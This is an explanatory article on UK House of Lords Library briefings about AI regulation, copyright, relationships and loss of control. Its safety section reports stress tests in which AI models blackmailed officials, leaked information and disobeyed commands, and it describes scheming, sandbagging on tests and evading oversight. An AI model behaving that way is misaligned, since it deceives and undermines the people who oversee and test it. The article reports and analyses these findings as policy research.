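# House of Lords Library briefings on artificial intelligence

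## What is the House of Lords Library, and how does it cover AI?

The House of Lords Library is the research service of the upper chamber of the UK Parliament. Its staff answer questions from members of the Lords, known as peers, and write briefings to prepare them for debates and bills. Anyone can read the briefings on the Library's website, according to UK Parliament's *The House of Lords Library*. Several published since 2022 are about artificial intelligence: how the UK should regulate it, whether people might lose control of it, and how it affects copyright, jobs and friendships.

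The Library opened in 1826, after a committee of peers asked for a collection of English law books. The Lords was then also a court, and the Library traditionally supported mainly the judicial work of the House, according to *History of the House of Lords Library* (Greenhead, 2011). That began to change in 1958, when the first life peers (members appointed for life, who do not inherit their seats) arrived and wanted more help. In March 1977 a working group under Lord Eccles, a former minister, recommended a proper research service, which led to the present Library. The Library had ten staff in 1976 and well over thirty by 2011.

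Matthew Purvis, then head of research services, put the number at around 45 in *Behind the scenes at the House of Lords Library* (2017) and described the researchers as "generalists with a set of sharp research skills". They had produced over 300 briefings in the previous year and handled 1,698 requests for bespoke ones, so the published briefings are only part of what the Library writes. Regular briefings are also fairly recent. In PoliticsHome's *An open book*, the Lords librarian, Patrick Vollmer, recalled that the Library prepared very few briefings in advance when he joined in 2002 as one of four researchers. He made them a regular product after becoming head of research in 2013. By the time of the interview, he had 14 researchers and the briefings received 850,000 hits a year.

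### The Library's neighbours

MPs have their own service, the House of Commons Library, which traces its history to the appointment of its first librarian in 1818. It does much the same job as the Lords Library. BBC News' *The Commons library* describes its impartial briefings to MPs on subjects from education to Brexit. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) works for both Houses and specialises in science and technology. House of Lords Library's *How to search our research* explains that readers can search all three services from the Lords Library's website. The services also use one another's work. For example, the Lords Library's 2023 briefing on AI took its definitions of "narrow" and "general" AI from the Commons Library.

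Lords select committees have a different role from the Library. A select committee is a group of members whom the House appoints to take evidence on a subject and report on it. It can recommend action to ministers, and the government normally replies in writing. When the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee examined large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, it questioned witnesses from Google DeepMind and the German company Aleph Alpha in person. It also collected written submissions, whose reference numbers run to at least 120.

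The Library does not call witnesses or make recommendations. It works from published material, so any recommendation in its briefings comes from someone else, such as a committee, campaign group or think tank. The Library is easy to confuse with Lords committees because both publish under the name of the House of Lords and the Library often writes briefings about committee reports.

### What it publishes and what it promises

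The House of Lords Library sorts its publications into three types. Research briefings are longer PDFs on a bill, a debate or a topical subject. In Focus articles are shorter, appear on the web, and cover topical issues and business before the House. The Current Affairs Digest, which is not itself a briefing, is a monthly round-up of articles from the specialist press, blogs and journals.

In a notice attached to its briefings, the House of Lords Library promises "impartial, authoritative, politically balanced information" and says it makes "every effort" to have its facts correct at the time of publication. But it does not necessarily update briefings to reflect later events. The briefings offer general information and are not a substitute for specific advice. The House accepts no liability for errors or omissions, or for the content of outside links. Authors will discuss a briefing with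 peers and their staff, but they cannot advise members of the public.

The Library's promise to be "politically balanced" commits it to setting out competing positions fairly, but not to judging which has the better evidence. Its AI briefings mostly leave that judgment to the reader. Politicians can also use the Library's impartial text to argue for one side. In March 2024 the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] Debate* (Hansard is the official record of what members say), praised the Library's "excellent" guide to a bill on AI. He read out its neutral statement that the bill would depart from the government's current approach, then used it to argue for the bill by immediately complaining of the government's "timidity".

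### AI on the parliamentary timetable

The House of Lords Library publishes a briefing on every major item of business in the chamber. For AI this means that the diary of the House largely decides what gets covered, and when. Four kinds of business matter here:

- A private member's bill is one that a member who is not a minister introduces. In the House of Lords Library's own summary, such bills rarely become law without government support, and usually need cross-party support too.
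- Second reading is the first debate on a bill's general principles.
- A take-note motion lets the House discuss a subject or a committee report without deciding anything.
- A question for short debate is a time-limited debate in which a member questions the government and a minister replies.

House of Lords Library briefings tend to appear about a week or less before a debate. In May and June 2026 the Library published its briefing on the Sporting Events Bill eight days before second reading, and its briefings on the Financial Services and Markets, Commercial Payments and Steel Industry (Nationalisation) bills five days before.

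The Library's AI briefings have also come out shortly before debates. The House of Lords' *Artificial intelligence policy in the UK* (2022) was published eight days before a debate on a report by the Liaison Committee, which oversees the other Lords committees. The House of Lords Library (2023) published its briefing six days before a debate on advanced AI and its risks. The briefing on the private member's bill that Lord Clement-Jones was discussing came out four days before second reading; UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2023) gives the date of the briefing and Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* the date of second reading. The House of Lords Library's article on autonomous AI and its *AI regulation in the UK* (2026) each open by naming the question for short debate they were written for.

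| Published | Briefing | Business it served |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2022 | *Artificial intelligence policy in the UK: Liaison Committee report* | Debate on the committee's report, 25 May 2022 |
| 18 July 2023 | *Artificial intelligence: Development, risks and regulation* | Lord Ravensdale's take-note motion, 24 July 2023 |
| 18 March 2024 | *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* | Second reading of Lord Holmes of Richmond's private member's bill, 22 March 2024 |
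| Late December 2025 or early January 2026 | *Potential future risks from autonomous AI systems* | Lord Fairfax of Cameron's question for short debate, 8 January 2026 |
| By 4 June 2026 | *AI regulation in the UK: Debate on the need for cross-sector legislation* | Lord Holmes's question for short debate, 4 June 2026 |
| Between 15 May and 5 June 2026 | *Artificial intelligence: Impact on human relationships and society* | The Archbishop of Canterbury's take-note motion, 5 June 2026 |
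| About September or October 2026 | *Screen use, artificial intelligence and social media: Impact on children and young people* | No debate named in the Library's summary |
| About October 2026 | *Is AI weakening the value of a university degree?* | No debate named in the Library's summary |

Lord Holmes initiated two of the six debates. He ended his June 2026 speech by demanding a cross-sector AI bill "now" (Hansard, 2026), more than two years after the House had debated his own bill. When a peer puts a subject down for debate again, the Library writes a new briefing with new sources. If no peer raises a development in AI, the Library may not cover it until it publishes a topical article.

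The last two rows appear to be topical articles of that sort. They are the only additions since July 2026 with AI in the title. Their dates are estimates based on their positions in the House of Lords Library's list of science and technology research, which runs newest first. Both discuss AI in relation to another subject, one to children's screen use and the other to the value of a degree. None of the newest articles on the Library's site in early December 2026 had AI in the title. They covered subjects such as pancreatic cancer, energy bills and the refurbishment of the Palace of Westminster.

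Purvis's word "generalists" is accurate. The House of Lords Library's page for one researcher lists three of the briefings in the table, on autonomous AI, cross-sector legislation and university degrees, alongside work on fertility law, child poverty and microplastic filters for washing machines. This range probably helps newcomers, since the author has recently had to learn the subject too. It also means that a briefing's quality depends heavily on the sources its author found in the time available.

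### One briefing in detail: AI and human relationships

For example, Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) entry for 5 June 2026 records the Archbishop of Canterbury's motion, which asked the House to take note of AI's impact on "human relationships and society". The House of Lords Library (2026) organised its In Focus briefing for the debate around those two subjects and listed it as a 13-minute read.

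The briefing opens with six key points. Over half of people aged 16 and over use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content on request), and the youngest use it most. Some people use it for companionship. Evidence about the effect on relationships is limited, though some writers fear long-term harm. There may also be benefits for vulnerable and neurodivergent users. The last two points are about society at large. The Library expects significant effects but describes the evidence as "still emerging".

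The British numbers come from Ofcom, the communications regulator, which published them in April 2026. In 2025, 79% of 16 to 24-year-olds and 74% of 25 to 34-year-olds used generative AI tools. The article reproduces Ofcom's table of what users do with them. Work or education leads at 47%, followed by factual information at 45% and curiosity at 43%. "Someone to talk to/as a friend" comes last, at 12% of users, or roughly 6% of all adults, since only a little over half of adults use the tools.

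The comparison with the United States is weaker. According to the key points, companionship was the least common use in the UK but the most common in the US. The American source is a *Harvard Business Review* list of the top ten uses, from which the article gives a rank but no percentage. The American category is also different. The body of the article calls it "therapy and companionship", but the key points leave out therapy. If a peer told the chamber that Americans befriend chatbots far more than the British do, the claim would go well beyond what these two sources can support.

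The Library says little is known about the central question, how AI companions affect human relationships. It describes effects that academics and commentators "have posited", and attributes each idea by name. Kim Malfacini, whom it identifies as working for OpenAI, summarises the worry that people who get more from AI companions will learn to meet each other's needs less. Justin Keeler and Brett Murphy suggest that some people may see little point in the effort human relationships take. Rahul Ravi, a professor, describes the issue as a choice of short-term over long-term rewards. The Library also presents the opposing argument that designers could build AI to improve people's social skills, and that companion apps give users a safe place to practise.

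The briefing is carefully written, but its whole discussion of effects rests on four pieces, one of them an article on the news and comment site The Conversation. It uses Keeler and Murphy for part of the case against AI companions and also for part of the reply. It gives the benefit to neurodivergent people one sentence, credited to Malfacini, and never returns to the benefit to "vulnerable" users mentioned in its key points. The briefing sets out the arguments fairly, but it doesn't cite any of the four pieces for a measurement of what has happened to anyone's relationships.

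The second half briefly covers work, education, health, the creative industries and the environment. The Library has more data here and handles some of it well. It reports that employment has fallen in jobs exposed to AI, such as programming, but notes that it has also fallen in hospitality, which has little exposure, and that interest rates or the business cycle may be part of the cause. It writes that an NHS trial "reportedly" saved staff 43 minutes a day, and the source is the government's own announcement. The finding that two-thirds of secondary teachers think AI has weakened pupils' critical thinking comes from a teaching union's survey, but the article presents it as the view of secondary teachers in general.

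Each of the five topics ends with a "Read more" list of three entries, mostly official reports and work from established institutes. The entries vary in age. The education list, for example, includes an American government report from May 2023, which was three years old by the time of the debate. The article's 35 references give dates and often page numbers, which makes it easy to check.

The briefing's sources are worth checking. Its section on the environment states that data centres are expected to consume 1,050 terawatt hours of electricity by the end of 2026, between the annual consumption of Japan and Russia. The reference, given as "As above", is to an explainer dated 17 January 2025 from MIT News, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's news service. The briefing gives the forecast in the present tense and without a date, so peers preparing for a debate in June 2026 had a forecast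 for that year that was more than 16 months old. The same explainer is the only source for the list of environmental harms, including the estimate that a ChatGPT query takes about five times the energy of a web search. More recent work was available, and the briefing's own reading list includes items from September 2025 and March 2026. The forecast may have been reasonable when MIT News published it, but it was already old when the briefing came out, and the Library's warning about updating covers changes after publication.

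Two speakers in the debate cited figures that are not in the Library's briefing. According to Hansard, the Archbishop cited a study, which she did not name, in which chatbots invented information between 3% and 27% of the time. The next speaker cited a survey of 1,000 boys aged 12 to 16 in which 26% preferred an AI companion's attention to real human connection. He also told the House that he had prepared with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which had summarised the philosophical positions on relationships for him.

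## What do the briefings say about regulating AI in the UK?

In July 2023 the UK had no law written for AI, and the government did not want one yet. The House of Lords Library's briefing of 18 July, prepared for Lord Ravensdale's debate on advanced AI, explained why. Almost three years later, under a different government, another Library briefing stated that the UK had no AI-specific legislation or regulators. Between the two briefings, the Lords had passed an AI bill, and Labour had promised one in opposition and set it aside in office.

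### The 2023 briefing and the white paper

The 2023 briefing defines narrow AI as a system for one task, such as recognising speech, which cannot adapt to another. It defines artificial general intelligence as a system that can do any intellectual task a human can. One proposed test is whether the system could learn ordinary jobs, such as library assistant or roofer. The briefing also describes foundation models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which learn from very large datasets and can adapt to many tasks. By these definitions ChatGPT is neither narrow nor general. The briefing does not mention this, but much of the later argument about regulation comes from it, because a medical regulator can assess a tool for reading scans, but it is much less obvious who should assess a model that also marks homework and writes code.

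The House of Lords Library took its list of AI's benefits from a European Parliament summary, which includes better healthcare, safer transport and crime prevention. It took the risks from a list of fifteen that the futurist Bernard Marr had published on the Forbes website. They include opaque decision-making, bias, job losses, misinformation, the concentration of power in a few companies and, listed last, existential risk. The list is a serviceable checklist, but it does not show which risks researchers had already measured and which were guesses.

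The briefing's figures are now dated. It reported 3,170 AI companies in the UK, with £10.6bn in AI revenue and about 50,000 staff in AI roles. The revenue figure is for 2021/22, before ChatGPT came out. The consultancy PwC had estimated in 2021 that 7% of UK jobs faced a high risk of automation within five years and just under 30% within 20. The five-year period has now ended. In 2023 the Library already warned that newer research, including OpenAI's, pointed to more exposure in better-paid work, whereas PwC had expected the heaviest losses in lower-paid clerical jobs.

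The briefing focuses on the March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. In it, the government set out a sector-based approach in which existing regulators would oversee AI in their own fields under existing law. They would apply five principles: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress (a way to challenge a decision and have it put right).

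The principles had no legal force. Ministers feared that rigid new requirements would hold back innovation, and they wanted regulators to use their expertise to fit the principles to each setting. After an initial period, the government expected to give regulators a legal duty to have due regard to the principles, unless monitoring showed that the system worked without one. Government staff would watch for risks and gaps, but there would be no new AI regulator.

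Ministers admitted that some risks fall across regulators' remits or in the gaps between them. The Equality Act 2010 covers discrimination by an AI system, for example, but the government did not yet know whether consumer law would properly protect someone who buys an AI-based service.

The Library contrasted the UK's approach with the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, which sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The EU would ban the worst uses, such as social scoring by governments, and put strict obligations on high-risk ones, such as software that sorts job applications. Chatbot users should know they are dealing with a machine, and spam filters would face no new rules. ChatGPT had already complicated this scheme, because a system with many uses can fall into more than one risk level, and members of the European Parliament were adding separate duties for foundation models.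 In the United States, Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, found that the approach was spread across federal agencies and had uneven results.

The closing comparison of the EU and US systems relies on a single report, by former Labour prime minister Sir Tony Blair and former Conservative leader Lord Hague. They wanted the UK to diverge from the EU, stay broadly in line with US standards in the near term, and set up its own AI regulator in the medium term.

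Lord Ravensdale wanted legislation sooner than ministers did. In the debate, he called the white paper "pretty sensible" but thought that events had partly overtaken it (Hansard, 2023). He asked the government to put the five principles into law as a minimum. He compared the arrival of a superintelligence to the white sails of Cortés's fleet appearing to the Aztecs in 1519, and concluded that this meant regulation.

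### Lord Holmes's bill

Four months later Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, introduced a private member's bill that would have written the principles into law and gone a good deal further. The text, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, has nine clauses. The first six contain the scheme:

- Under clause 1, the secretary of state must create an AI Authority. It would make sure that existing regulators take account of AI and do so consistently. It would also look for gaps between them, review existing law, monitor risks and accredit independent auditors.
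- Clause 2 lists the principles to which the authority must have regard. They start with the white paper's five and add others, for instance that AI should meet the needs of older and disabled people, and that any burden should be proportionate to its benefits.
- Clause 3 is about regulatory sandboxes, in which businesses test new products on real consumers, on a small scale and with a regulator's support.
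- Under clause 4, any business that develops, deploys or uses AI must have an AI officer, who would ensure that its use is safe, ethical and unbiased. Companies would also report on their use of AI under the Companies Act.
- Under clause 5, anyone involved in training AI must give the authority a record of all the third-party data and intellectual property they used, and assure it that they had informed consent. Suppliers of AI products must provide labels and health warnings, and businesses must let accredited auditors examine their systems.
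- Under clause 6, the authority must run a long-term programme of public engagement.

The remaining clauses define AI, allow ministers to create offences and fines, and extend the bill to the whole UK.

In its briefing of 18 March 2024, the Library wrote that the bill "would represent a departure" from the government's approach. That description is accurate but leaves out how much Lord Holmes had borrowed from the government. The authority's functions of horizon-scanning, supporting testbeds and promoting interoperability with foreign rules come almost word for word from the white paper, in which the government gave them to its own central staff. At second reading, Lord Holmes also argued that if the principles were "good enough to be in the White Paper", ministers should commit to them (Hansard, *All 4 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 22nd Mar 2024*, 2024). The larger departures are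 in clauses 4 and 5, which put duties on businesses themselves. Clause 4 has no exemption for small firms, though Lord Holmes explained that the officer it requires was a role and need not be "a whole person in a start-up".

Hansard records that Lord Clement-Jones, quoting the Library's line in support of the bill, told the House that the Library "warns us" of a departure. The warning was his own addition. The sentence he read out contains no judgment, and an opponent of the bill could have quoted it equally well. He then said he wanted more than the bill offered, including cross-sector rules based on risk and specific regulation in fields such as financial services.

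Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, also supported the bill. He liked its simplicity and thought that self-regulation, backed by the courts and Parliament, should be reconsidered. Lord Young of Cookham, another supporter, had looked in the white paper and the later consultation outcome for a list of the UK's regulators and what they regulate, but found none. He wanted the search for gaps in regulation to go ahead even if the rest of the bill failed. The bill itself refers throughout to "relevant regulators" without defining them.

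The bill would also let ministers change the authority's functions and principles by regulations, or dissolve the authority after consultation. These powers are in tension with Lord Thomas's view that the regulator must be independent. The bill sets no maximum for the fines. The Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, which checks whether bills give ministers too much law-making power, covered this bill and seven others in its *4th Report of Session 2023–24* (2023).

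Viscount Camrose, the minister, set out the government's objections in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024). He thought that central staff in his department could do the authority's work for now. He also thought it was too soon to require AI officers, even at the developers of the most capable systems, and that for most uses the burden would be disproportionate to the risk. He said no labelling technology had yet proved workable at scale. He agreed with Lord Holmes about sandboxes and still expected to need the duty on regulators. He believed that every country would eventually have to legislate, once it understood the risks of the most capable systems. Much of the disagreement was about timing, and the government's position on this was weak because the minister gave no test for when that understanding would be good enough. Lord Holmes had already asked what ministers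 would know in 12 months that they did not know then.

According to Hansard, the House dropped the bill's committee stage on 24 April because nobody had tabled an amendment, so peers never went through the clauses line by line. After third reading on 10 May, the bill went to the Commons. It fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 general election, as Lord Holmes recalled in Computing's *Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords*. He reintroduced it on 4 March 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] 2024-26*.

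Lord Holmes aimed most of his bill at business. In the March 2024 debate, Lord Clement-Jones had complained that the public sector had no compliance mechanism and no public register of automated decisions. He later introduced a private member's bill, the Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill, and the Library published a briefing on it on 4 December 2024. The bill would require public authorities to carry out impact assessments and keep transparency records for systems that make decisions or help officials make them. People could take complaints to an independent dispute resolution service. The bill is narrower than Lord Holmes's, but it covers decisions that people cannot avoid by switching supplier. Neither bill had become law by 1 June 2026, when the law firm RPC noted in *Part 1* (2026) that the UK had no standalone AI legislation.

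### Labour's planned AI bill

At the third reading of the Holmes bill, Lord Leong said that a Labour government would "urgently introduce binding regulation". Labour won the election two months later. In the 2024 King's Speech, which set out its planned laws, the new government promised to regulate the developers of the most powerful AI models. The planned bill would have made companies' voluntary commitments to the government legally binding, according to RPC, and observers expected it in late 2024.

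The government did not introduce an AI bill, and ministers' answers in the Lords became steadily vaguer. In April 2025 Lord Vallance, the science minister, said that the government "remain committed" to AI legislation (Hansard, 2025). In July, according to Hansard, ministers were preparing a consultation on it. On 17 November, in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025), Baroness Lloyd of Effra would not confirm the timing of any bill and reminded peers that the law already regulated AI. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill, but it included a regulating for growth bill, which would let businesses test new products in sandboxes across the economy.

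RPC reported that the delay was "apparently" meant to bring the UK into line with the more pro-innovation United States. Lord Holmes was more critical, telling Computing that the government seemed to be siding with "the US and Big Tech". Both accounts suggest that Labour changed course to move closer to the US, but RPC hedged its claim and Lord Holmes is the chief campaigner for a bill.

### The case for and against in June 2026

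The House of Lords Library prepared a briefing for Lord Holmes's question for short debate on 4 June 2026 about the case for cross-sector legislation (a single AI law for all fields of use). The Library wrote in its summary that the government had moved from its planned bill to "a more targeted approach". Supporters want cross-sector legislation to address a broad range of current and future risks, while critics fear that excessive burdens would stifle innovation.

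The summary describes two different proposals. Labour had promised rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Lord Holmes wanted common principles for every use of AI, including sifting job applications. A government could sensibly adopt either proposal without the other. In the debate, Lord Harper, a Conservative, treated them as one by asking why ministers had dropped their commitment to a cross-sector approach, and the minister did not correct him.

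The strongest argument for Lord Holmes's version was about gaps in regulation. According to Hansard, he described young people who don't know that AI systems have rejected them for jobs, and who would have little redress if they did. Lord Thomas argued that bias, confidentiality, transparency and copyright raise the same problems in legal services as elsewhere, so one set of principles should guide all sectors, with adjustments for each. Lord Clement-Jones cited a finding by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, that 89% of the public support an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. That is good evidence of demand, but it does not show whether one regulator would do the job better than several.

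Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, argued that regulating AI at the point of use misses dangers that arise while companies are developing a model. His example was Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had held back from the public because of its capabilities. A less careful company might not do the same. Lord Young of Acton used the same model to argue that companies already have a commercial reason to put safety first. He pointed out that Anthropic had submitted it to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. One company's choice is weak evidence for either conclusion, but Lord Young's argument depends on nearly all developers behaving well, since a single careless one could create the danger Lord Watson described.

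Lord Young's other argument, which was better, was that new rules may protect the firms they are supposed to restrain, because large companies can afford compliance departments and start-ups often cannot. Baroness Antrobus, a Labour peer, doubted that cross-sector rules could suit warfare. Lord Markham, for the Conservatives, thought no single regulator could act across every field. He also returned to the example of the Aztecs, this time to warn against regulation. He said a small, technologically advanced Spanish army had beaten a much larger one, and Britain should not restrict itself.

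Several peers took positions between the two sides. Lord Harper, a Conservative, opposed a single regulator but wanted a short law requiring existing regulators to adopt common principles. Ministers had said in 2023 that they expected to introduce a similar duty. Baroness Harding of Winscombe, also a Conservative, asked for a commission like the 1980s Warnock committee on human embryology before any legislation.

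Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, accepted that regulation and growth are not a trade-off, and so dropped the objection that the Library attributes to critics. She argued that regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, because AI has many uses and regulators know their sectors. In January 2026 the government had asked 19 regulators for plans to enable safe AI innovation, and laws such as the Online Safety Act already covered some of the technology. Lord Holmes then asked what happens in a field that has no competent regulator, and how the government would keep its approach consistent. Baroness Lloyd said that consistency is not always the first priority, but did not answer the question about fields without a competent regulator. Ministers had acknowledged this gap in the white paper three years earlier.

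### The position at the end of 2026

Parliamentary pressure grew after the summer. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, called for new legislation in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The committee's chair wanted a single AI regulator. In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed gaps in the UK's safeguards in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The paper's headings include statutory powers to gain access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop.

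Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that ministers were divided about how far rules should go. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that in October the government nevertheless tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The Library had prepared its briefing on that bill for a second reading in July, three months before the clause appeared.

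The government still had no plans for a general AI law. Ministers wanted international agreement first and hoped to use the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to get it, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 7 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the BBC a further reason, that a UK law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026). If so, the October clause might carry some of the same risk, since it would also apply to foreign developers. The Library's June summary does not mention this argument, and the critics it describes were worried about the burden on innovators.

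## How do the briefings treat AI safety and loss of control?

The Library's In Focus article for a short debate on 8 January 2026 appears to be its first to cover loss of control, the AI summits and the AI Security Institute at any length. Its July 2023 briefing came out before the first summit and the creation of the institute. The debate was on a question from Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, who asked what ministers were doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable. His question quoted Sir Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, who warned in October 2025 of future AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control".

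The House of Lords Library article gives a calmer account of MI5's view than Lord Fairfax gave in his speech. It quotes McCallum at length, including his remarks that he was wary of "hype and scaremongering" and was not forecasting scenarios from Hollywood films. Lord Fairfax left out those remarks and dropped the words "potential future" when he repeated the warning (Hansard, 2026). He also recommended the film *Ex Machina*, in which, he said, the AI does not let anyone pull the plug.

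### Passive and active loss of control

The Library takes its framework from the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Passive loss of control happens when people stop overseeing a system properly. Its decisions may be too fast or complex to follow, or people may trust automated decisions too much (automation bias). Competition may also lead organisations to automate more than they can supervise.

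Active loss of control happens when an AI system itself undermines human control. Someone may have designed it to do so, either to cause harm or to protect it from interference. It can also happen by accident through misalignment, where a system's behaviour conflicts with what people intend or value. The distinction matters for policy because an employer could reduce automation bias with more staff and better training, but these would do little about a system that works against its supervisors. Most of the article is about active loss of control.

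The Library names one cause of misalignment, goal misspecification, in which the objectives developers set lead a system to pursue goals they did not intend. Its example is a 2025 study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, who gave AI models harmless business goals in an imaginary company and stress-tested them. Some models blackmailed officials, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands. The example is an awkward fit because the goals were harmless and the problem was how the models pursued them. The Library says the company was hypothetical, but it doesn't report how often the models used blackmail or what led to it.

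In the debate, Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park called a similar experiment with an Anthropic model "a glimpse of what losing control looks like". An experiment designed to provoke bad behaviour can show that it is possible, but is poor evidence of how common it will be.

A misaligned system might also scheme, which means pursuing its goals by evading oversight. It could lie, hide information or "sandbag", researchers' term for deliberately doing badly on tests to conceal what it can do. The Library gives sandbagging only a one-sentence definition. It deserved more space, because the UK's main safeguard is a government body that tests models.

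### The summits

The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries there signed a declaration that AI could bring substantial risks from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control". At Seoul in May 2024, the Conservative government signed another declaration, supporting an international code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. In February 2025 the Labour government refused to sign the statement from the Paris summit, which the Library describes as mainly about inclusivity and sustainability. The Library doesn't explain the refusal, which is a gap because peers were about to question ministers on their approach to safety and would have wanted to know whether safety was the reason.

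The article contains at least one factual slip, a reference to "the 30 countries that attended" the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) lists 28, plus the European Union, and Lord Colgrain used the correct figure in the debate. The article also has "rough AIs" where the author presumably meant "rogue AIs". Neither mistake affects the argument, but a peer could easily have repeated the wrong number in a speech.

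Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, attended the next summit, in Delhi in February 2026. In June, according to Hansard, a minister still listed the summits among the UK's main routes to international cooperation. By November the government had turned to the G20. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the UK's 2027 G20 presidency. Under the compact, people would be able to tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how developers manage the risks. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

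### The AI Security Institute

The Conservative government launched the AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit. Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to reflect "serious AI risks with security implications". Lord Clement-Jones complained in the January debate that the new name confused two distinct concepts. Loss of control remained on the agenda despite the change. The UK government had mentioned it in the document introducing the institute, and Kyle, the technology secretary at the time of the renaming, wrote in 2025 that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

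The institute tests AI models for dangerous behaviour and develops ways to reduce the risks. The Library describes two lines of work on loss of control, one on checks that stop systems from undermining human oversight and the other on making systems do what people intend. It also reports that in January 2025 the government said it would make the institute a statutory body. The legislation could also give the institute powers over companies.

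Almost two years later the government has not done this. The web page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still describes the institute as a research organisation within a government department. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, rate the institute's work highly and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. But they point out that it cannot compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. A company with something to hide could refuse to take part, which is a serious weakness in a safety system built on testing.

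Even so, the government has relied more heavily on the AI Security Institute since January. In May the institute agreed to work with its Australian counterpart and published a report on whether AI will become harder to oversee. When peers asked about AI legislation in July, the minister mentioned the "world-leading" institute in reply, according to Hansard. In October ministers announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. They also said they would consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules could protect hospitals and utilities from loss of control, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

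The institute's warnings have become stronger. In January the Library quoted the institute's December 2025 finding that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control "are improving". The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, told Burnham in a letter of 29 November 2026 that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they said they were "highly uncertain" about this. They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

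### The minister's answer

Lord Leong replied for the government on 8 January. According to Hansard, he said the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models (the most advanced ones) and that developers were using the findings to strengthen safeguards. He said the institute would also distribute up to £15 million for research into keeping advanced AI controllable. He accepted that some experts expected AI with human-level general intelligence by 2030.

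Lord Leong repeated that most AI should be regulated at the point of use. Lord Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this gave the developers of general AI "a free pass". Lord Leong answered that AI has several levels, such as infrastructure, data and models, and that the government was still working out which to regulate. He later added that his personal view was that it would be very difficult to have one bill "to cover everything". The bill promised in Labour's manifesto was much narrower than that, so his objection did not explain why it had not appeared.

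He did not respond to crossbencher Baroness Kidron's request for the institute to have more autonomy and power. His answer to Lord Fairfax therefore consisted of testing, research funding and cooperation with companies and allies. None of these measures would let the government stop a developer that had lost control of a model or was about to.

The Library's article prepared peers well for this part of the debate. It reported that Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, had told a Commons committee in December that she was considering action in "specific areas" rather than a single large bill. It also cited the manifesto promise and the Guardian's report that the bill had been delayed, so a peer who had read it could see which question Lord Leong was avoiding.

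Viscount Camrose, for the Conservatives, thanked the Library for its "very helpful notes" and said it had needed to include a definition of artificial general intelligence. The January article defines superintelligent AI, a hypothetical system that could outcompete people at every cognitive task, but not artificial general intelligence. The definition he mentioned is in the 2023 briefing, which the article links to, so he may have been working from both.

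### Whose recommendations?

The Library ends its article with proposals from four organisations, and all of them want more safeguards:

- The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a comprehensive legal framework, with mandatory tests before developers release general-purpose models and powers for regulators to intervene.
- ControlAI, a campaign group, wants a ban on developing superintelligent AI.
- RAND, a US-based research organisation that the government had commissioned, recommends an agreed definition of loss of control, criteria for detecting it, and plans for escalation and containment.
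- The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, wants to keep autonomous AI out of critical infrastructure and to set up international off switches. It would also make cloud providers liable for escaped systems running on their hardware.

The Library quotes nobody who thinks these measures are unnecessary, too expensive or unlikely to work. It mentions a "debate" about whether superintelligent AI could threaten human existence, but identifies the two sides only in reference 17, which cites an article from each. One is by Andrea Miotti in Time, which the Library also uses as its source for ControlAI's proposed ban. In the other, published in the Economist in July 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues that such fears are overdone. The Library includes none of his arguments in the text.

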